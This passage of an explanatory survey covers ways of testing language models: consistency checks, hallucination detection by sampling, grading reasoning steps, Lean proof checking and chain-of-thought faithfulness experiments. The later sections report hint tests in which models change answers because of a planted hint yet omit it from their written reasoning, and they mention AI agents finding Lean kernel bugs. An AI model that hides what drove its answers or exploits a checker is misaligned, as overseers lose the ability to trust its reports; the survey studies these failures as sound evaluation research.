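Shuffling the edges also hurt G1 most. Herbst and colleagues suggest that a sorted list helps because it keeps each node's edges together, while a model has to search the whole of a shuffled list to find them. A wrong answer after shuffling is still an error, but it may come more from this extra searching than from misunderstanding the graph. In *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?* (2024), accuracy was also lower with random order than with orders that follow a search through the graph. In *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026), renumbering the nodes and shuffling the edges together lowered the larger G1 model's score by 15 percentage points.

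### One graph in four formats

*GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a bigger change of presentation. Its benchmark, GT Bench, covers 24 classical graph problems and gives every graph in four equivalent formats: ordinary prose, a structured template with keywords and indentation, an adjacency list, and an adjacency matrix. The matrix has a row and a column for each node, and its entries show which pairs of nodes have an edge.

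The format made a large difference even to a simple question. When models had to say whether two nodes were connected in a graph with few edges, accuracy ranged from 60.5% in the worst format to 89.1% in the best. If the models saw the same graphs in both formats, at least 28.6% of their answers must have been right in one format and wrong in the other.

Across all the problems, the differences for each of the eight models were smaller:

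| Model | Worst format | Best format | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.4% | 29.4% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.4% | 40.7% | 7.3 |
| Phi-4 | 38.8% | 44.9% | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.7% | 44.9% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 47.6% | 3.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 62.1% | 71.3% | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 1.9 |
| o3-mini | 87.4% | 90.2% | 2.8 |

The scores of the two strongest reasoning models varied little across formats, but so did those of Llama-3.1-8B, which did badly in all of them. A small gap between formats is therefore not evidence of skill. It also doesn't show that a model's answers are consistent, since a model that scores 90% in two formats might fail on a different tenth of the graphs in each. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models may vary less.

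No format was best for everything. Matrices tended to work best for graphs with many edges, and prose for graphs with few. When GPT-4o was given all four formats at once, its accuracy fell to 40.3%, below its score with any single format.

### Decisions that people can't mark

A program computes the answers in GT Bench, so accuracy can be measured directly. Consistency tests matter more where no such answers exist. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) begins with chess engines, which play far better than the people who might judge their moves. In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing about the game. The researchers gave Leela Chess Zero 200,000 such positions in several orientations. Leela rates a position from -1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and its ratings of the same position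 differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. In each of these roughly 180 positions, at least one of the superhuman engine's ratings was badly wrong. A deliberate search for failures found up to nine times more than random sampling.

Competent people may disagree about who should get bail, but they can still agree that a longer criminal record shouldn't improve a suspect's chances. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases the model denied bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one.

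For forecasts, a correct answer exists but nobody knows it yet. The researchers tested four relations and counted violations above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years move only in the possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
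| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third relation applies to quantities such as the 100-metre world record, which can't get slower. Violations of each relation are measured on a different scale, so the columns are easier to compare than the rows. To check whether some mismatches came from randomness in the models' replies, the researchers repeated identical questions four times. They found that randomness explained less than 20% of the large violations in the rewording test.

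### Do consistent forecasters predict better?

Inconsistent forecasts invite a bet that can't lose. If a forecaster gives two candidates a 60% chance each and only one can win, a bettor can sell the forecaster a ticket on each candidate for 60 cents, payable at $1. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used guaranteed profit as a common measure for ten kinds of inconsistency. In their version, a simulated market sets the prices. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, the profit is:

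V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a V of about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also have a sum ten points away from 100%, but V is about 0.057, because a ten-point error matters more when one outcome is nearly certain.

By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini violated the rule about opposites on 58% of the questions from prediction markets. The researchers then asked whether consistency predicted accuracy on questions whose outcomes they knew. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A positive correlation in this table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

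| Check | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Results on the conditional check tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions, but on the news questions, forecasters that did better on the check on opposites tended to be less accurate. There were few forecasters, and part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies, the forecasts became more consistent on the targeted checks but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the check on opposites perfectly without using any knowledge of the questions. It fails the conditional check because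 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, which may help explain why that check was more informative.

Later results are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple checks that compare possible outcomes of a single event. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) says that forecasts are usually incoherent when a model forecasts related events separately. Training may reduce this incoherence indirectly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which training on the outcomes of forecasts reduced kinds of incoherence that the training didn't target.

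### Agreement among repeated samples

A tester can also ask the same question several times. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, so a model that lacks a fact may make up a different answer each time. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used this in *SelfCheckGPT* to look for errors in 238 biographical passages by GPT-3. They generated 20 more passages on each subject and had a model judge whether each one supported a given sentence in the original. The sentence's score was the share of passages that didn't support it, so a sentence supported by 15 of the 20 would score 0.25.

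Human annotators labelled 73% of the 1,908 sentences as at least partly inaccurate, so a detector that guessed at random would have an average precision of about 73%. The best version of SelfCheckGPT reached 93%. It reached 67% at picking out accurate sentences, where guessing gives 27%. Its scores for whole passages had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ones. This rose to 0.86 when the researchers replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, so repeated samples were a useful but weaker substitute for a reference text.

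Comparing short answers raises the problem of wording again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, dealt with it by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by a language model. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

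SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

Here x is the question, the sum runs over the meanings c, and P(c | x) is the probability that the model's answer has meaning c. The main method calculates P(c | x) from the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. A simpler version, which performs about as well, uses the share of samples in each group.

Suppose a model gives these five answers when asked how many roads the shortest route from A to F uses:

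| Sampled answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Four roads. | 4 |
| It takes 4. | 4 |
| You need four roads to reach F. | 4 |
| Five. | 5 |
| The shortest route has five roads. | 5 |

The two meanings have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so:

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367 ≈ 0.67

The entropy is 0 when all five answers agree and at most ln 2, or about 0.69, when they have two meanings. Counting each of the five wordings as a different answer would have given ln 5, or about 1.61, even if all of them had meant "four".

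Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and tested whether high entropy predicted mistakes. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. Later tests gave lower averages. Results for Falcon-7B in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) range from 0.665 to 0.831 on five datasets, with a mean of 0.74. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) reports an average of 0.610 across 18 combinations, which rose to 0.726 with a different test of whether two answers match.

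A more basic problem is that the grouping can count harmless differences between answers as uncertainty. This happened in one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, where some samples gave the year of an event and others the full date. The problem is worse for open-ended questions, which can have several right answers. If a user asks for any shortest route from A to F, and three samples go through B and two through C, semantic entropy is again 0.67 even though all five answers are right.

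### Errors that repeat

All these tests can miss an error that the model repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from those that varied. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low figures follow largely from the definition, since identical answers have no entropy whether they are right or wrong. Less predictably, varying errors became much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

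Common misconceptions are a likely source of repeated errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and obtained a score of only 0.58. Farquhar and colleagues define confabulations as wrong answers that vary arbitrarily, which excludes repeated errors. But *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same word for errors that persist through every rewording.

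How much a pass proves depends on how often errors cause mismatches. Suppose a tester asks each question in two versions that must have the same answer. Let e be the share of questions on which at least one of the two answers is wrong, and v the share of those questions on which the answers differ. The mismatch rate is then m = e × v. Since v can't exceed 1, e must be at least m, but setting an upper limit on e requires a minimum for v. If v is at least 50%, a mismatch rate of 3% means that e is at most 6%. If v could be zero, a model with no mismatches could have any error rate, even 100%. A value of v measured on an older model may be too high for a newer one, if the newer model's errors are mostly cases where it gives the same wrong answer to both versions.

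More varied relations can expose some of these errors. A model that counts towns instead of roads will answer five for the distance from A to F, and will pass all three tests on the road map. But every route from A to F goes through D, so the distances from A to D and from D to F must add up to the distance from A to F. Counting towns gives three for each part, which adds up to six instead of five.

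## Checking reasoning step by step

A model's answer can be correct, and stay the same in every rewording, even though the reasoning behind it is wrong. Suppose a user asks how many roads the shortest route from A to F uses, and the model replies in five steps:

| Step | Valid? | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A road leads from A to B. | Yes | Yes |
| 2. A road leads from B to D. | Yes | Yes |
| 3. A road leads from D to C. | Yes | No, it leads away from F |
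| 4. A road leads from C to F. | No, there is no such road | Yes |
| 5. The shortest route therefore uses four roads. | No, it doesn't follow | Yes |

The answer, four, is correct, so a program that checks only the number gives full marks. But the route A-B-D-C-F uses a road from C to F that isn't on the map. Adding that road wouldn't make the reasoning correct, because A-C-F would then need only two roads.

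A step is valid if it states a fact given in the problem or follows from the problem and the earlier steps. It is relevant if it helps reach the answer. A solution is complete if it includes everything needed to establish the answer. The reply above is also incomplete, because it doesn't show that three roads are too few.

Solutions to hard problems often reach the right answer despite faulty steps. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, asked experts to examine mathematical solutions by 12 open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found errors in 3.5% of those for school problems from GSM8K and 51.8% of those for olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. These figures are not current error rates, because the models are now old and the researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions when the experts couldn't agree.

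Sound reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a test of engineering calculations for hypersonic vehicles, scores the answer separately from the reasoning, which it grades with a rubric (a written list of criteria). For some models, 7% to 12% of replies had sound reasoning but a wrong answer, typically because of a small arithmetic error.

### Measures that need no reference solution

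Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed 18 automatic measures of step-by-step reasoning, most of which need no reference solution. One group uses embeddings of whole sentences to test how closely each step matches the problem:

alignment of step i = (1 + max cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)) / 2

Here hᵢ is the step, sⱼ is a sentence in the problem, and the maximum runs over all sentences. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. ROSCOE calls the average over all steps "faithfulness", but it measures how close the steps are to the problem's text, not whether they led the model to its answer.

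Another measure looks for contradictions. It uses a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither:

consistency with the problem = 1 − max P(hᵢ contradicts sⱼ)

The maximum covers every pair of a step and a sentence, because a single contradiction can ruin an argument.

Neither measure would likely catch the imaginary road from C to F. The sentence describing it closely resembles true entries in the list of roads, so its alignment would be high. No single entry contradicts it, because the road's absence follows only from the list as a whole.

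Completeness is even harder to measure this way. ROSCOE's measure of missing steps compares the solution with a reference solution and finds the reference step with the weakest match. An explanation that starts from the bottleneck at D could therefore score lower if the reference solution counts outward from A, even though both are complete.

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, split each step into premises and a conclusion. They measured correctness by the probability that the premises imply the conclusion, and by the absence of contradictions with the problem and earlier conclusions. They also measured informativeness, which is close to relevance, by how much a step helps a separate language model predict the answer:

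information gain of step i = ln P(answer | steps 1 to i) − ln P(answer | steps 1 to i − 1)

If a step raises the probability of "four" from 25% to 50%, the gain is ln 2, or about 0.69. A step that leaves the probability unchanged has a gain of 0. The formula uses the solution's answer, right or wrong, so a false step can count as informative. Step 4 might score well because it completes the route, so ReCEval also needs the correctness measures. On each measure, a solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

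Both teams tested their measures on human-written solutions into which they had planted errors, and on model-written solutions that experts had judged. They reported Somers' D. For pairs in which one solution has an error and the other doesn't, it is the share of pairs that a measure ranks correctly minus the share that it ranks wrongly, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Prasad and colleagues compared the two suites:

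| What the measure had to detect | Best ROSCOE measure | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: invented information | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Planted: an irrelevant sentence | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Planted: a step repeated word for word | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Experts' judgments: arithmetic errors | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Experts' judgments: overall quality | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The last two rows cover model-written solutions to GSM8K problems. A value of 0.36 means that, ignoring ties, ReCEval ranked the better solution higher in 68% of pairs. Planted errors were generally easier to detect than the faults experts found in real output, so results on planted errors alone would make the measures look much better than they are.

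The scores also need recalibrating for each kind of problem. Golovneva and colleagues found that a cutoff that separated repetitive solutions from good ones in one dataset would have marked almost every solution in another as repetitive. Only about 73% of the human-written solutions in Prasad and colleagues' data had a positive information gain at every step, so a step without positive gain isn't necessarily bad.

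Both suites use language models far weaker than today's, but the suites' definitions don't depend on those models. A modern model grader can apply the same criteria directly.

### Step labels from people

People can judge the steps instead, and a model can learn from their labels. The best-known collection of these labels is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains about 800,000 labels on steps from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions.

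Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. They marked all other steps negative. The labels therefore combine validity, relevance and ease of checking, and a correct calculation could be marked negative if it was too hard to follow. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extended step labels to other subjects, similarly labels a step bad if it takes extensive effort to verify.

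To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method. For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mainly chose solutions with wrong answers that their best model so far had scored highly. About 14% of the solutions reached the correct answer, but 73% of the labelled steps were correct.

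Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. The score for a whole solution is the product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Five steps with a probability of 0.95 each give a score of 0.77, and ten give 0.60, so the rule slightly favours short solutions.

The reward model chose the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the figure was 72.9%. On these questions, a reward model trained only on final answers reached 63.8%, and taking the most common answer reached 61.3%. These results are good evidence that step labels help to find right answers, but weaker evidence that the model scored the steps accurately, because a chosen solution with a right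 answer counted as correct even if one of its steps was false.

The reward model failed to detect some plausible errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The problem is to find the probability that the bags end up as they started. The solution counted five ways to swap balls of the same colour, which gave 1/6. There are ten ways, because Bob can return either of the two balls he now has in the colour Alice moved, so the correct probability is 1/3.

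Relevance can be especially hard to label consistently. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labelled the steps of a system that searches for documents before answering. Its labels were compared with a stronger model's, and kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the label depended on whether the step added useful information. The 0.12 is less certain because reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit, but low agreement is unsurprising because what counts as useful depends on the reader.

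### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench tests graders. A grader reads a problem and a solution, and must give the number of the first wrong step or report that there is none. For the five-step reply about the road map, the correct response is step 4. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because later steps are hard to judge. If a solution miscalculates x as 2 instead of 3, the algebra that follows may contain no mistakes but still not lead to the right answer.

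The benchmark has 3,400 solutions to problems that range from school to olympiad level. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics examined each solution, and the researchers added up to two more if the first three disagreed. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts gave the same verdict. Many experts had hesitated to judge a proof when they weren't sure how to solve the problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions, which the PRM800K labellers did not have.

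The score is again called F1, but it combines different quantities from the F1 for lists of routes. Here a is the share of faulty solutions in which the grader finds the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A grader that accepts everything has a = 0 and scores 0, however many correct solutions it reads. The 2024 results, with F1 as a percentage, included:

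| Grader | School problems (GSM8K) | Olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Reward model trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd reward model | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

The two models trained to reason at length before answering, o1-mini and QwQ, did best. Math-Shepherd probably scored low because it was trained on automatic estimates of how often a step leads to the right final answer, instead of on human labels. The step with the imaginary road from C to F could get an excellent label this way, since anyone who continues from it will probably reach the right count of four roads.

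Recent work still finds human-style labels hard to replace. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a reward model with large-scale step supervision had the best overall result on ProcessBench, while a model trained on automatically produced pseudo-labels scored very low. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested two small general models on faulty solutions only. Qwen2.5-7B found the first error in 52% of GSM8K solutions and 33% of Omni-MATH solutions. Guessing from a step's position alone could reach about 19% and 23%, so the model was using the content of the steps, though not very well. These results don't show how well the strongest current models can do.

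*GPRM* (2026) explains that a newer benchmark, PRMBench, requires models to find every wrong step, not only the first. This gives a fuller diagnosis, but it brings back the difficulty of judging steps that follow from a mistake.

Graders may also disagree with the key because the two define an error differently. *LeanPRM* (2026) trained a grader to flag the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a gap as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. During training, the number of flags placed before the official error rose from 158 to 379. The researchers suspect that the difference in definitions explains most of the disagreement between their grader and the key, but they haven't checked the early flags.

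### Proofs that a program can check

Formal proof removes much of this uncertainty. The author, human or machine, writes the claim and its proof in a precise language, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. Lean, which dates from 2013, is the most widely used such system in mathematics. It reduces the need for repeated manual checking, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A small program called the kernel does the final check. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that only the kernel needs to be trustworthy, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from an expert or an unreliable model.

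For the road map, the claim might be that every route from A to F uses at least four roads. Lean would accept any valid proof, whether it started from the bottleneck at D or counted outward from A. It would reject the five-step reply because the claim that a road joins C and F can't be proved. A program can therefore mark the argument without a reference answer, even though there are countless acceptable ways to word it.

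Lean can't check whether the formal claim matches what people meant. Suppose someone enters the map but forgets the road from D to E, leaving no route from A to F. Lean would then accept a proof that every route from A to F uses at least 100 roads, because any claim about every route is true when there are none. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't help someone travelling the real roads.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. A careless version that doesn't exclude 0 is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although no valid proof of it can exist.

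Much of this checking remains to be done, as OpenAI's release of mathematics in October 2026 shows. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. A day later it withdrew three. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, and Lean would have rejected a formal proof that depended on the wrong sign.

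Lean code can pass without covering a paper's main result. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries, so the code doesn't confirm the conjecture itself.

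Reading the statement can be a large job. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem when the post appeared, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of one important family of groups. The successful proof is evidence that the definitions are right, since a badly wrong version would probably have been unprovable. But some mistakes make a claim easier to prove, as the missing road shows.

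The kernel can have bugs too. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding them. Lean now includes several independent checkers, one of which, con-leche, has a mathematical proof of its consistency. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner, who created the checker, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

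Translation into Lean adds a separate source of error when the aim is to grade an argument in ordinary language. *LeanPRM* labels each step by translating it and running Lean on the result. In one example, a step correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the translation named the library's theorem in a form that Lean didn't accept, so the step was labelled wrong. A translator could also repair a faulty step without anyone noticing. A passing Lean proof establishes only the formal theorem, so the accompanying paper may still contain unsound sentences.

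### Sound steps and the source of an answer

Even a perfect check of the written steps cannot show whether the model used them to reach its answer. It might have taken the answer from a hint in the prompt and written the argument afterwards. If that argument is valid, Lean and the experts who annotated ProcessBench would still accept it, and a traveller could rely on the result.

ReCEval's information gain measures how much the steps help a separate model predict the answer, so a clear explanation written after the answer could score very well. Prasad and colleagues note that a chain of reasoning may not reflect the internal process of the model that wrote it. Testing whether an explanation is faithful in that sense requires experiments that change the model's input or its written reasoning and record what happens to the answer.

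## Experiments on whether explanations are true to the model

An explanation can convince people without being faithful to the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a judge who reads a program's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge assumes the explanation accurately describes how the program works, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst kind, because it gives the judge no reason to look further.

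### What human ratings measure

People who rate explanations can judge only how plausible they are, because they see the question, the answer and the explanation but not the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need the explanation.

Suppose a model answers that the shortest route from A to F uses four roads, but only because four was the usual answer to such puzzles in its training text. A faithful explanation would give that reason. Most readers would rate it poorly and give high ratings to a neat but unfaithful argument about the bottleneck at D. Comparing the explanation with an expert's solution doesn't help, because the solution shows only how the model should have reasoned.

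Better decisions by users aren't evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with more sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights never showed which words influenced the system.

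Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation leaves something out, so anyone who looks hard enough will nearly always find a case where the explanation is unfaithful. They consider it more useful to ask how faithful a model's explanations are for a particular task or kind of input.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a user adds "a professor thinks the answer is five" to the question about the shortest route, and the model's answer changes from four to five. If the model then explains that it counted A, B, D, E and F, and doesn't mention the professor, its explanation omits the probable cause of the change.

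Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023, and Anthropic researchers applied it in 2025 to reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that models in the Anthropic study acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test with three small open models and three sets of multi-step questions. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a label in the prompt's formatting code, or a black square beside the suggested answer. They chose the hinted answer at random from those the model hadn't given, and counted only cases in which the model switched to it. For every combination of model, question set and hint, the written reasoning didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of these cases. The figure was as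 low as 65% in some tests of two larger models.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers detect a mention. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automatic classifiers in a hint test of reasoning models. One classified 69.7% of the explanations as faithful and the other 82.6%, though the models' ranking stayed stable. Zaman and Srivastava used a model grader that agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. As with the two graders who passed nearly every reply, agreement can be high even when a grader is poor at detecting the rarer verdict.

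A model may acknowledge a hint in its reasoning but not in the answer that the user reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* therefore sorts 10,506 hint-influenced answers by whether the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning, its final answer, both or neither.

Zaman and Srivastava object that omitting a hint makes an explanation incomplete, but not necessarily unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything that happens inside a large network. To test whether the models could mention the hint, they generated 128 replies to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k replies would mention it:

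faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of replies that gave the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. With the professor's hint, one small model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With the other two hints, extra attempts made little difference to the small models.

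The 0.9 result shows that the model can report the professor's influence, but not that it usually does. If each reply had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 replies would be about 89%. Someone who read a single explanation would then miss the hint most of the time.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Researchers can also leave the question alone and interfere with the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this at Anthropic with a model of 175 billion parameters. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, generated 100 samples of reasoning for each question, and made four kinds of change:

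| Change to the reasoning | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Cut it off after a given sentence | Whether the model had already settled on its answer |
| Add a mistake and let the model continue | Whether the model uses what it has written |
| Replace it with rows of dots | Whether extra computation alone improves the answer |
| Reword it | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information |

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population have at least four. The researchers then changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning. The model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%, which shows that its answer depended on the reasoning.

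To summarise the results, the researchers used the area over a curve. This is roughly the chance that the answer differs from the original one, averaged over the places where they cut the reasoning or added a mistake. These are four of the eight sets:

| Questions | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy gained by reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
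| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning in algebra and hardly at all in easy science, where it was already 96% accurate without it. On the logic questions, the reasoning influenced answers without improving them. Rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit of reasoning for this model probably doesn't come from extra computation or a hidden code in the wording.

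On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often predict the answer without any written reasoning. A low score may therefore mean only that the question was easy for the model.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that an explanation is false. Someone who sees at a glance that the route uses four roads can still give an accurate account afterwards, and Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer may be faithful. A model might also keep its answer because it read the text carefully and corrected the planted mistake. A changed answer shows that the reasoning affected the answer, but the reasoning may still leave out other influences. For example, the professor's remark could lead a model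 to count towns instead of roads, and that count could lead it to answer five, even if its reasoning never mentions the remark.

### Editing the question

In ordinary use, prompts rarely include a hint about what to answer. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) made smaller edits in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They trained a program to insert a few words that would change a model's answer, then checked whether the new explanation contained any of those words.

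In one example, the task was to decide whether a description of a musician in a black suit implied, contradicted or left open the statement "A tall person in a suit." The model correctly answered that the description left it open. After the program changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model correctly answered that the description contradicted the statement, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which does not mention blue.

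Atanasova and colleagues tested four versions of T5-base, a small model that predates today's chatbots, on three datasets. They combined the trained program's edits with random insertions of adjectives and adverbs. For the version that did worst on each dataset, they found an unfaithful explanation for 37%, 59% and 52% of all test questions. Trying more insertions would probably uncover more failures, so these figures aren't general rates of unfaithfulness. They acknowledge that an insertion might change the answer indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the text.

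In a separate test, the researchers built a new question from the reasons in each explanation. If those reasons were enough to produce the original answer, the model should have given the same answer again. On a dataset of statements that violate common sense, up to 40% of explanations failed. This test needs explanations in a predictable form, and they couldn't construct it for one of their datasets.

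A model that repeats the whole question in every explanation will always mention the inserted word, so it will pass a test that checks only for omissions. To prevent this, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) requires the explanation to mention the word if it changed the model's decision and to leave it out if it didn't. Its example adds "secretly" to a sentence about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report.

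### Comparing causes with stated reasons

A single inserted word reveals little about the reasons already in the question. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured how much each part of a question influenced the answer, and compared this with how often the model cited it. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question, such as the ages or genders of two job candidates, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept is the average difference between the model's answers before and after the change:

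effect = average of Σ P(y | x′) ln [P(y | x′) / P(y | x)]

Here x is the original question, x′ is an altered version and y is a possible answer. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if each answer has the same probability for both versions.

Suppose a user asks for any one shortest route from A to F. The model chooses the route through B 80% of the time when the prompt lists B's roads first, but only 50% of the time when the roads are in another order. The effect of the order is:

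0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.2) ≈ 0.22

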